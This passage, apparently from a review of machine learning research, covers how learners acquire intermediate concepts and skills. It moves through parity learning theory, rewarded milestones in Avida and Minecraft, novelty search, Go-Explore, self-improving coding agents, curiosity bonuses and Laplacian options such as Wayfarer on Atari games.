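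This lower bound applies to SGD with added noise. No known method proves a similar bound without noise, although the researchers do not expect noiseless SGD to do better. The number of steps also excludes the work of finding the easy strings. If one string in 100 million is easy, the theorem's dataset must have roughly ten billion examples or more to contain enough of them. Curricula for language models, covered in a later section, also depend on a supply of problems that the model can already learn from.

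### Labelling the intermediate steps

A teacher can instead supply the answer to every intermediate step. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that this lets a neural network learn an otherwise unlearnable problem. In its main example, the answer is the product of the relevant inputs, which make up half of all inputs. The training data include the products of pairs of relevant inputs, then the products of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. For 32 relevant inputs, this gives 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 labelled results in five levels.

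In training by teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one. After training it has to use its own results, so mistakes can build up. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. If each of the 31 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. They also prove that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, needs only polynomially many updates in the number of inputs when trained this way.

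The result extends to every function computable in polynomial time, if the training data include enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn in polynomial time from the final answers alone. Including intermediate results can therefore make a function learnable even when no shortcut like Gaussian elimination exists.

Kim and Suzuki prove a similar result for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model writes out the intermediate products before the final answer, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. With teacher forcing, it can learn the task in a single large update. Each intermediate result is +1 or −1 and equals the product of two earlier ones, so multiplying all three together always gives +1. Over n examples, these products add up to n, whereas the total for three unrelated values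 is only around √n in size. With enough examples, the correct pair of earlier results can therefore be clearly identified from the gradient.

Their experiments used 64 inputs, of which 8, 16 or 32 mattered. For 32 relevant inputs they compared four ways of training:

| Training method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Labels for every step, but the network builds on its own earlier results | Some steps improve, but the final answer stays at the level of guessing |
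| Labels for every step and correct earlier results | Solves the task |
| Labels for every step and a check on the network's own earlier results | Solves the task |

In the second method, early mistakes corrupted the later steps, even though every step had its own label. The check in the fourth method blocks later steps until the outputs they depend on are informative, so the network learns one level at a time. Kim and Suzuki prove that a version of this method needs only log2(k) updates for k relevant inputs, or five for 32. Besides a signal for each concept, the learner needed the earlier concepts to be reliable before it built on them, much as Simon's watchmaker needed stable subassemblies.

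Even with the check, a teacher is still needed, because the training loss includes the correct intermediate results. To produce them, somebody has to know which inputs matter and how to combine them.

### Many levels and the need for depth

In the original staircase, each new term adds one input. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (July 2026), Ren, Wang and Lee study hierarchical staircases, in which a new term can combine several earlier terms, so the products can double in length at each level. With 64 inputs, their main example contains 32 products of two inputs, 16 of four, and so on up to one product of all 64, for a total of 63 terms on six levels. An unknown rearrangement at each level determines which terms combine.

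The learning method trains one layer at a time. Each layer forms products of the inputs and the terms found so far, and keeps only those that help to predict the target. For the example with 64 inputs, it considers 8,129 combinations per layer, or about 57,000 over seven layers, compared with about 1.8 × 10^19 possible products. The method also removes duplicates, which would otherwise multiply from layer to layer and soon fill the network. Deciding which terms to keep is a version of the utility problem, and the method can solve it here because it can test each term against the target.

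Ren and colleagues prove that the number of examples and the running time are polynomial for any hierarchical staircase in which each term combines at most a fixed number of earlier ones. The running time also depends on the number of terms and the size of the smallest weight. They further prove that networks with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate the main example when d is large. Such networks behave almost like sums of short products, but at least a third of the target, measured by the squares of its weights, lies in products of √d or more inputs. The number of layers must therefore grow with d, and growth in proportion to log d is enough for this example.

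The negative result assumes smooth neurons, limited weights and a width polynomial in d. The positive result uses an unusual network with a built-in step for selecting features, and the researchers leave the ordinary method of training all layers together to future work. The positive result is still strong evidence that a learner can build many levels of abstraction efficiently. But every level of the target contributes to the answer, so each new concept reduces the error as soon as the network learns it. If the target contained only the product of all 64 inputs, the method would have nothing to select in its first layer.

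### What carries over to agents

All these learners receive examples from a source that does not depend on what they have learned. An agent, by contrast, has to gather its own experience and may never see the situations in which a concept would be useful. In the cliff walk, for instance, random play almost never reaches the reward. In the parity problem, every example comes with an answer that is informative in principle, but it is hard to work out from the examples which change would improve the learner. The parity results show that concepts that become useful only after several steps can be hard to learn even with abundant experience.

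The longest gap probably matters for agents too, since it also mattered in the simple search examples. For an agent, a staircase would be a task in which each new skill earns some reward and makes the next one easier to learn. Experiments with simulated evolution create such tasks by rewarding simpler functions, as the next section describes. None of the theorems show that natural tasks have this structure, and Barak and colleagues leave open how often practical problems contain parts that resemble parity.

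Hidden progress carries over less well to agents that learn only from reward. It depends on answers that vary from example to example, so that small correlations can accumulate in the weights. If every attempt earns zero reward, the agent gets no signal about how to improve, and longer training does not help until an attempt succeeds.

The size of the savings may also differ. Wies and colleagues contrast their exponential improvement with a 2022 result on subgoal rewards in reinforcement learning, where the proven saving is only proportional to the number of subgoals. That result concerns value iteration, which plans from a known model of the environment, so it does not limit what subgoal rewards can save during exploration. The clicks on the lock in the previous section saved far more, but the agent there could try any sequence of presses at any time. In most environments, it would first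 have to return to the point where the next skill begins.

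## Rewarded milestones and stored intermediate solutions in simulated evolution and games

Natural selection keeps changes that help an organism now, but the many parts of an organ such as the eye seem useful only together. Darwin thought such organs evolved through many intermediate stages, some of which served a different purpose. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues evolved computer programs to test how much the usefulness of those stages matters.

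Their software, Avida, holds a population of 3,600 short programs, called digital organisms, that copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each organism is a loop of instructions from a set of 26, and copying errors occasionally change, add or delete an instruction. Each new organism replaces an old one, so organisms that copy themselves faster become more common. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and 35 did nothing.

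An organism got more processing time if it performed logic functions on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest function was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings match. Nand is the only one of the 26 instructions that does any logic. It outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nand operations, plus instructions to move data around, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Eight simpler functions need between one and four nand operations. Performing a function multiplied an organism's processing speed by 2^n, where n is the number of nand operations the function needs, so the simplest functions doubled the speed and EQU multiplied it by 32.

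The researchers then varied which functions earned this reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row never found EQU, even though they tried more programs on average than those in the first row (21.5 million against 12.2 million). With zero successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is far below the first row's 46%.

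The middle row combines 36 environments, each without a reward for one or two of the simpler functions. In every environment, at least one population in ten evolved EQU, and the drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance. Each level of difficulty has two simpler functions, so four of these environments had no reward for a whole level. EQU still evolved when one level had no reward, but not when all four had none. Similarly, a network can learn the merged staircases in the previous section without a separate signal for every intermediate term.

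EQU also reused parts of the simpler functions. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The final mutation changed a single instruction, so nearly everything EQU required was already in place for other reasons.

### Harmful steps and the choice of milestones

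Of the 111 mutational steps that led to EQU in the traced population, 45 increased fitness when they arose, 48 had no effect and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and may have spread only because a helpful mutation followed soon after. But the last step before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared.

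They checked the same step in all 23 successful populations. It was harmful in five, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. A learner that rejects every change that lowers its score would have missed these routes. But the losses were brief. Only two organisms ever carried the mutation that destroyed NAND, and the next mutation in their line of descent produced EQU. A population can survive a brief loss, but all 50 populations in the last row failed, which suggests that it can't get through a long series of steps without reward.

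Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment toward success by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on useful simpler ones. That is a fair answer about biology, but for a learning system it means that the designers supplied the signal. However, they did not need to know the route to EQU. They rewarded every logic function of one or two inputs except the trivial one that repeats its input, and no single simpler function was necessary for reaching EQU. Rewarding a broad family of simple achievements takes much less knowledge than specifying the right sequence.

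### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

Minecraft, a video game set in randomly generated worlds made of blocks, has a longer chain of steps. To get a diamond, a player chops logs and makes planks, sticks and a crafting table, then a wooden pickaxe. The player uses the wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, then uses the stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. Smelting the ore in the furnace provides iron for the pickaxe that can mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one.

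*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) presented DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a designed curriculum. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of its actions, and improves its policy by practising on those predictions. All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of games.

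Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025) described this as learning the task without being shown how to play. No one demonstrated the game, but the agent received a reward of 1 the first time in each game that it obtained each of the 12 items in the chain, from the first log to the diamond. It also saw a record of which items it had already obtained in that game. Hafner and colleagues took the list from the MineRL competitions, so the milestones came from people who already knew how to get a diamond. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) explains that the organisers rewarded each next item on the way to the diamond.

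Hafner and colleagues accurately call these rewards sparse, since there are only 12 in a game of up to 36,000 steps. But each of the 12 items earns a point as soon as the agent gets it, so the agent never has to collect several of them before its reward rises. Hafner and colleagues report no run that rewarded only the diamond, so their results do not measure how much the milestones contributed.

The agent's settings suggest that the contribution was large. DreamerV3 trains on predicted sequences only about 16 steps long, less than a second of play, and relies on a learned estimate of later rewards. That estimate multiplies a reward's value by 0.997 for each step of delay. A reward one minute away, or 1,200 steps, counts for about 3% of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away counts for less than one part in 10^31, so on its own it would have practically no influence on whether the agent chops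 a log.

Milestones alone were not enough either. Hafner and colleagues trained three other algorithms with the same rewards, and none found a diamond. Their average totals were 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points, against 9.1 for DreamerV3. In separate tests on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it observes, and less on learning from reward. Features the agent learns without reward therefore appear to help it use the milestones.

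Other Minecraft-like tasks show the same limit. In *Craftax* (2024), a fast game for testing agents, every achievement earns a reward, yet no agent made progress on the harder achievements in a billion steps. Exploration bonuses did not raise the total score. In a simpler version of the game, the agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) collected a diamond in 35% of games after 10 billion steps of training.

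Researchers still provide the intermediate steps in newer work. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) rewards 12 kinds of event leading to an iron pickaxe. The pickaxe earns 30 of the 140 available points, and the steps before it earn the rest. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learns from recorded human play and follows a sequence of prompts through the intermediate tasks. Even *Possibility Before Utility* (2022), whose crafting tasks reward only the final goal, supplies a separate signal for completing each subtask.

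### Searching for novelty instead of a goal

The designer has to decide which early achievements to reward, and an obvious choice can mislead the search. For example, a two-legged robot that earns points for distance may learn to fall as far forward as possible. A robot that first tries to step may fall sooner and earn less, so selection removes it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) addressed this by removing the goal from selection and rewarding only new behaviour.

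They tested this method, novelty search, on simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. It works as follows:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it ends up.
2. Find the k nearest end points among the other robots and an archive of earlier ones. The robot's novelty score is the average distance to those points.
3. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot's end point to the archive.
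4. Select the robots with the highest scores as parents, and create new robots by combining and randomly changing their networks. Some changes add neurons or connections.
5. Stop if a robot has reached the goal, and otherwise repeat.

Once many robots have stopped in the same dead end, another one that stops there scores close to zero. The search then favours robots that stop elsewhere, even if they stop farther from the goal.

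In the harder of the two mazes, which had dead ends close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and needed about 35,000 trials on average. When Lehman and Stanley instead selected robots for ending close to the goal, only three of 40 runs succeeded, about as many as with random selection (four). Novelty search and selection by distance to the goal both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and selection by distance about 56,000. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked farther than robots selected for how far they walked.

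The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed two outer walls from the harder maze. Novelty search then succeeded in five of 100 runs and selection by distance in two, a difference that could be due to chance. A robot could now leave the maze and wander off in a slightly new direction, which counted as new behaviour but did not help it learn to get around walls.

Novelty search can avoid this failure even when the space of behaviours is large. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route (400 numbers instead of two), novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. They suggest that starting with small networks helped, because these produce simple behaviours before complicated ones. The enclosed maze also forces a robot to learn to steer around walls to reach anywhere new. With two walls missing, reaching new places became much easier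 than learning to steer well.

Novelty search also depends on what is recorded about each robot. When the only record was the robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and could discard the one on the right path. Dividing the maze into a grid of only 16 squares slowed the search to about 117,000 trials, but it still reached the goal because distant places counted as different.

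Novelty search can therefore preserve a step that earns no reward, if the step changes the recorded behaviour and few other changes look equally new. Concept learning may not meet the second condition. In the parity problem with 30 inputs, a product of nine of the ten right inputs would be new, but so would the other 14 million products of nine inputs.

### Saving places and returning to them

An agent can also waste an intermediate step by failing to get back to it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways this happens. In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising place. In derailment, the random actions it takes to explore disrupt the route back. The paper's method, Go-Explore, stores the places it has visited and returns to one of them before exploring further.

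Go-Explore picks a stored place, favouring those that seem promising, and returns to it by reloading the simulator's saved state. In Atari games, it then takes up to 100 random actions and stores any new places it finds. If it reaches a known place by a shorter or higher-scoring route, it keeps the better route. To limit the number of stored entries, it groups similar situations into cells. The simplest version shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and groups screens that produce the same picture into one cell.

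In the cliff walk from the first section, with 30 positions, random play needs about a billion steps. An agent that stores every position it reaches and always resumes from the farthest one needs about two attempts per position, or about 60 in total. Even if it resumes from a random stored position each time, it needs only about 900.

Go-Explore's exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions, which would fail if the game varied slightly. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore use the list to train a policy with a modified form of Salimans and Chen's method, in which the agent starts near the end of a recording and then from progressively earlier points. Go-Explore uses its own routes instead of a human recording, so the search has to find only one good route before ordinary training can begin.

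These are the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, where the average human score is 4,753 and the best previous algorithm had reached 11,618:

| How the agent returns | What defines a cell | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reloads a saved state | Coarse picture of the screen | 43,791 |
| Reloads a saved state | Room, position, level and keys | 1,731,645 |
| Uses a learned policy | Room, position, level and keys | 97,728 |

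Better cells raised the score about 40-fold, to well above the human record of 1.2 million. People who understood the game chose the features that defined these cells, and the same knowledge let the agent favour places with more keys or unexplored neighbours. Much of the gain therefore came from an abstraction that people supplied.

The version with a learned policy does not need saved states, but still scored about eight times as much as the best previous algorithm. Its score was still rising when training ended, so the table probably overstates the benefit of reloading. Its results are also some of the clearest evidence that learned skills can improve exploration. After returning to a place, the agent either took random actions or used its policy to head for another cell. By the end of training, the policy had discovered over four times as many new cells as random actions had, and its advantage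 had grown during training. Once the agent has learned to cross an obstacle, it can cross it again without having to rediscover how.

Returning by a learned policy can also fail. An earlier method, discussed in Uber's first paper on Go-Explore, remembered new states and learned to return to them, but scored only about 1,000 points on the same game. Uber's researchers suspected this was because the method could store only a fixed number of states and counted a return as successful only if the picture matched closely, including the positions of moving enemies.

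Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earns a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. Go-Explore reliably found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent given bonuses for entering rarely visited cells, defined the same way, never earned the reward, even with 50 times as much training. This suggests that, at least in this task, storing places and returning to them helps more than novelty bonuses alone.

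Storage becomes a problem if the agent treats too many situations as different. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) replaces the coarse pictures with a learned representation that estimates how much time separates two situations. In Gravitar, another Atari game, the original method stored an average of 7,376 cells after a million frames, while the new one stored 381 and scored higher. The learned abstraction reduced the number of stored places without anyone having to specify the features.

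The lock without a display allows no such grouping, so an archive would fill up with unfinished codes and nothing would show which one is nearly complete. Go-Explore works when many histories lead to the same place and few of those places matter. It also stores places in a game and reaches them through sequences of single actions, so its results provide little evidence about concepts built on several levels.

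### Coding agents that keep weaker ancestors

Software can always be restored to an earlier version, which makes an archive easy to use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea of an archive to coding agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets the model read, edit and run code. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program and leaves the language model unchanged.

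The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with a test. In each round, the system selects an agent from its archive, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring but giving every agent some chance. The selected agent reviews records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and stores it as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

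After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence for keeping weaker agents.

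Some of that apparent loss may be measurement error, though. The system used 60 tasks for most comparisons, and on that many tasks an agent with a true success rate of 40% will typically score about six percentage points above or below it. A dip in the score therefore does not establish that the change was harmful. Lenski and colleagues, by contrast, could test the effect of a mutation by reversing it.

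Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without an archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. That version always modified its most recent working agent, so a bad change handicapped every later agent. The comparison shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier agents, but not that it helps to keep weaker ones, because the version without an archive didn't keep its best agent either. A more direct test would compare the full archive with a system that always builds on the best agent so far.

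A large gain evidently does not require an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hill climbing, went from 17% to 53% on a different subset of SWE-bench. Because the two systems used different tasks, their scores do not show which is better. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine is also limited in how well it can improve itself outside coding, because people wrote its procedure for proposing improvements specifically for coding benchmarks and the system cannot change that procedure.

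### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wenyi Wang and co-workers introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, it estimates an agent's potential for further improvement by combining the results of the agent and all its descendants, which together form a clade. Selecting agents by their own scores assumes that a good agent will have good descendants, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine does not rely on this assumption.

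Suppose agent A solves 27 of 60 tasks and its two offspring solve 24 each. Agent B solves 21, and its offspring solve 30 and 33. A scores higher than B, but B's clade (B and its descendants) has the higher success rate, 84 out of 180 against 75. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually develop B's clade further. For each clade, it randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have more uncertain rates, so they still get some attempts. Wang and co-workers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run value of each clade would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions.

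*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the system solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. A 2026 successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, reached 78.3%. The two systems used different language models, so the increase can't be credited to how they select ancestors.

Descendants' scores can reveal the value of an early change that brought no immediate gain, but only after a later change raises those scores. If several changes must come together before the score rises, every clade looks equally good until one completes the set. Coding agents also have other guidance. The benchmark gives credit for each task solved, so many changes raise the score immediately, and the language model has learned from human software which tools tend to be useful. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another variant, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent provides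 a further signal by assessing the work on each Polyglot task before the full test. The system improves the reviewer along with the coding agent.

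## Curiosity rewards and skills discovered before any reward

In the Avida and Minecraft experiments, people chose which early milestones to reward. Without those milestones, an agent can reward itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. It adds this intrinsic reward to the task reward, so it has something to learn from while the task reward is still zero.

The simplest intrinsic reward equals 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. On the blind cliff walk, every new position earns the full bonus, so the bonus works like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe.

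Counting visits fails with images because a screen hardly ever repeats exactly. Bagaria and colleagues therefore use Coin Flip Networks, a 2023 method that estimates the count. Each time the agent sees a screen, the method flips a set of virtual coins worth +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the results from the screen. After N visits, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its N results. Squaring these averages and taking their mean across the coins gives about 1/N, and the square root of that is the bonus. Similar screens produce similar predictions, so a screen that differs only slightly from familiar ones earns a small bonus.

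Other methods reward surprise. A network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent's reward is the size of the error. As the network learns, the error shrinks and the agent moves on to things the network can't yet predict.

### Where curiosity goes wrong

Some observations stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. If a display shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore get more reward by watching the display than by exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Rewards based on visit counts have the same weakness, because a television tuned to static shows the agent a new picture at every step.

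A common remedy is to measure novelty only in features that the agent's actions affect. A network learns these features by predicting which action the agent took between two successive observations. Static does not help predict the action, so this training does not lead the network to represent it. The remedy is weaker when the agent's own action produces the noise, for example when pressing a button brings up a random picture.

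The bonus also fades with practice. An agent that has learned to reach a new room earns less each time it returns, until nothing rewards the behaviour. When a concept pays off only after several steps, it can lose its bonus before the agent finds the next concept that depends on it. Bagaria and colleagues point out that agents driven by novelty can perform impressively but do not form options, so they have no separate skill to transfer or plan with.

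### Why task reward seldom produces skills

Option-critic, a 2017 method, learns options directly from the task reward. It adjusts each option's policy towards actions that lead to more reward. It also adjusts when the option stops, by comparing the expected reward from continuing with the average over all the options available at that point. If the expected reward from continuing is 9.8 and the average is 10, the difference is −0.2, so the option becomes more likely to stop there.

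While every reward is zero, all these estimates stay near zero, so the agent can't learn options by comparing them, even though this is when it most needs options.

Option-critic can fail even when rewards are plentiful. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the options often shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option takes over and runs for the whole episode. Neither result contains any useful abstraction. The method's inventors said this happens because single actions are enough to solve any such task, so nothing in the reward favours longer behaviour. They added a fixed bonus for continuing, which later work justified as a deliberation cost. With a bonus of 0.5, the difference of −0.2 becomes +0.3 and the option continues. But someone has to choose the bonus for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues regard the general problem as unsolved.

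When option-critic does work, its options can be useful. In a grid of four rooms, the options helped the agent adapt when the goal moved, and some learned to stop near doorways. The original method has one level of options, but a 2018 extension added learning rules for more levels.

Other methods depend on reward less directly. In feudal methods, a manager network sets goals and a worker network earns rewards for moving towards them. The worker always has a reward to learn from, but the manager learns which goals to set from the task reward, and without that reward it may set goals that don't help the worker learn anything useful. In skill chaining, the agent learns a skill that reaches the final goal, then a second skill that reaches the states where the first one works, and so on back to the start. This resembles Salimans and Chen's backward training, and also needs somebody or something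 to reach the goal first. The skills run one after another without calling each other, so there is only one level of skills.

Another family of methods ignores the task and rewards skills for being easy to tell apart. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", a second network predicts from a state which skill the agent is using. The skill's reward is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct skill, minus the logarithm of that skill's share of all attempts. With ten equally common skills, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2, if the network assigns the correct skill a probability of 90%, and zero if it assigns all ten the same probability. Klissarov and colleagues note that the resulting skills tend to cover small areas. If each of the ten skills keeps the agent in a slightly different spot, they are already easy to tell apart, so the agent gains little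 by travelling further. These skills also form a single level.

### Finding weakly connected regions

The signal for learning Laplacian options comes from how the environment's states connect. For example, an environment might have two rooms of three states each, with A1, A2 and A3 on the left and B1, B2 and B3 on the right. Every state connects to the other two in its room, and a doorway connects A3 to B1. The matrix W has a 1 for each connected pair of states and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix D has each state's number of connections on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. Its row for A1 has a 2 for A1 itself, −1 for A2 and A3, and 0 for each state in the right room.

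The column vector u assigns one number to each state. The product uᵀLu is the sum, over all connections, of the squared difference between the two connected states' numbers. A small sum means that u changes smoothly as the agent moves around. The smoothest u gives every state the same number, which makes the sum zero, but this u contains no information about the environment.

To get something informative, we require the numbers to average zero and fix their overall size. Some numbers must then be positive and others negative, so u has to change somewhere. Suppose three states get +1 and three get −1. If u changes at the doorway, only one connection joins unequal numbers, and the sum is 2^2 = 4. Every other even split has at least four such connections, so the sum is at least 16. The smoothest numbers therefore change most at the doorway.

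The exact solution is an eigenvector of L, a list of numbers that multiplying by L only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and a smaller eigenvalue means a smoother eigenvector. The constant list has eigenvalue 0. The next smallest eigenvalue here is about 0.44, and its eigenvector is:

| State | Connections | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A3 (beside the doorway) | 3 | 0.56 |
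| B1 (beside the doorway) | 3 | −0.56 |
| B2 | 2 | −1.00 |
| B3 | 2 | −1.00 |

Changes in these values serve as rewards for two options, one for raising the value and one for lowering it. An agent that uses the lowering option to go from A1 to B2 receives 0.44 for reaching A3, 1.12 for crossing the doorway and 0.44 for reaching B2, or 2 in total. It would lose the same amount by going back, so it gains nothing by walking in circles. Unlike a novelty bonus, the reward for crossing does not fade with repetition, although it changes if the agent's representation of the environment changes. The cover-time method described earlier adds options between the two ends of the same eigenvector. Further eigenvectors mark finer divisions, and each can supply another pair of options.

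A region can be a stage of a game as well as a place. In a game with a key, the situations before the player picks up the key form one region and those afterwards form another, connected only where the player can take the key. An agent could therefore learn a Laplacian option for fetching the key before the key has led to any reward.

This signal still depends on a suitable structure. On the lock without a display, each history of presses branches into two longer ones. The smoothest eigenvector separates histories that began with one button from those that began with the other, because the two groups connect only through the empty history. Options based on it would help the agent reach longer histories in either group, but would not favour the correct code.

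### Wayfarer's loop of features, skills and experience

A game has too many screens to list in a matrix, so a neural network can instead learn to give similar values to screens that occur close together in time. Extra terms in the training objective keep the network's outputs different from one another and stop them from shrinking to zero. Lintunen and Machado note that researchers have typically trained such networks on data collected in advance, which assumes that something has already explored the environment. A 2023 method trained its network while playing, but used its options only for exploration.

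Wayfarer learns while playing and also learns when its options are worth using:

1. The agent starts with random actions and stores its experience, keeping up to the latest million steps.
2. The representation network learns six features from the stored screens. The first is constant, so the agent discards it.
3. The skill network learns two options for each of the other five features, one that raises it and one that lowers it. All ten options learn from the same stored experience.
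4. The main network learns from the game score how much each of the 18 joystick actions and ten options is worth, and usually selects the best.
5. The resulting experience goes into the store, and all three networks keep learning from it.

The early features cover only a small part of the game, but even rough options can take the agent to places that random actions would rarely reach. Data from those places then improves the features, which define better options. Wayfarer has only one level of skills, no matter how many times it repeats this loop.

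A smooth feature can also track something the agent doesn't control, such as a countdown timer. An option would then earn its reward just by waiting. Unlike the noisy television, this trap is slow and predictable. Wayfarer uses a similar remedy, training the representation network to infer the agent's action from two screens several steps apart. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the smoothest feature tracked the agent's position on the crossing with this training, rather than the two slowest cars it tracked without it.

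An option stops with probability 0.2 after each step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. For the step where an option starts, the main network learns the value of choosing that option, and for later steps it learns the values of the single actions the option took. It can therefore turn the option's behaviour into a policy that no longer needs the option. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent favoured options soon after it discovered a room and single actions once the room was familiar, which is consistent with this.

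### Ten difficult Atari games

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that other researchers had selected for hard exploration or long delays before reward. They used the same settings for every game and did five runs per game, each lasting 200 million frames. The table gives the median score across runs for seven of the games. Rainbow and IQN are agents without options, and Wayfarer uses parts of both. DreamerV3 is the agent from the Minecraft experiment.

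| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | 0 | −3 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,111 | 1,867 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
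| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

Wayfarer's advantage over Rainbow and IQN is largest in the first three games. The published Rainbow and IQN runs used slightly different game settings, which may have favoured them, so the comparison probably does not overstate Wayfarer's advantage. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, Wayfarer's median across the ten games was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. Poor results in games such as Skiing, where it scored below random play, lower the mean.

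Go-Explore scored far higher than Wayfarer on Montezuma's Revenge, but it used cells that people had defined. Wayfarer's score may also understate what its options make possible, since the average score rose above 7,000 when Lintunen and Machado kept the network's effective learning rate from decaying.

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to find a gun early in the case, which takes about 600 correct single actions in order. After 6% of training, a single option, the one for the smoothest feature, led all the way to the gun. By the end of training, it could steer through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. The researchers turned off the random stopping rule for these tests. In normal play, the agent would have to choose the option about 120 times in a row, so the option makes the route much easier to find but does not reduce it to one decision.

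Wayfarer learned useful skills in Pitfall! but never achieved a positive score, and Lintunen and Machado know of no other agent trained on a single stream of play that has. After 20% of training, one option could cross a deadly puddle, another could jump over holes and climb out after a fall, and a third travelled underground. The agent kept these skills because they earned their own intrinsic rewards. But its main network chooses among options by their effect on the score, and it had almost no positive score to learn from.

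### How much the options contributed

To measure what the options add, Lintunen and Machado trained a version of Wayfarer without them, for 100 million frames and three runs per game. The full agent's combined score was 2.51 times as high by the median, 1.21 times by the mean, and 1.44 times by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Options therefore helped by all three measures, but the size of the benefit varies widely with how the results from ten very different games are averaged.

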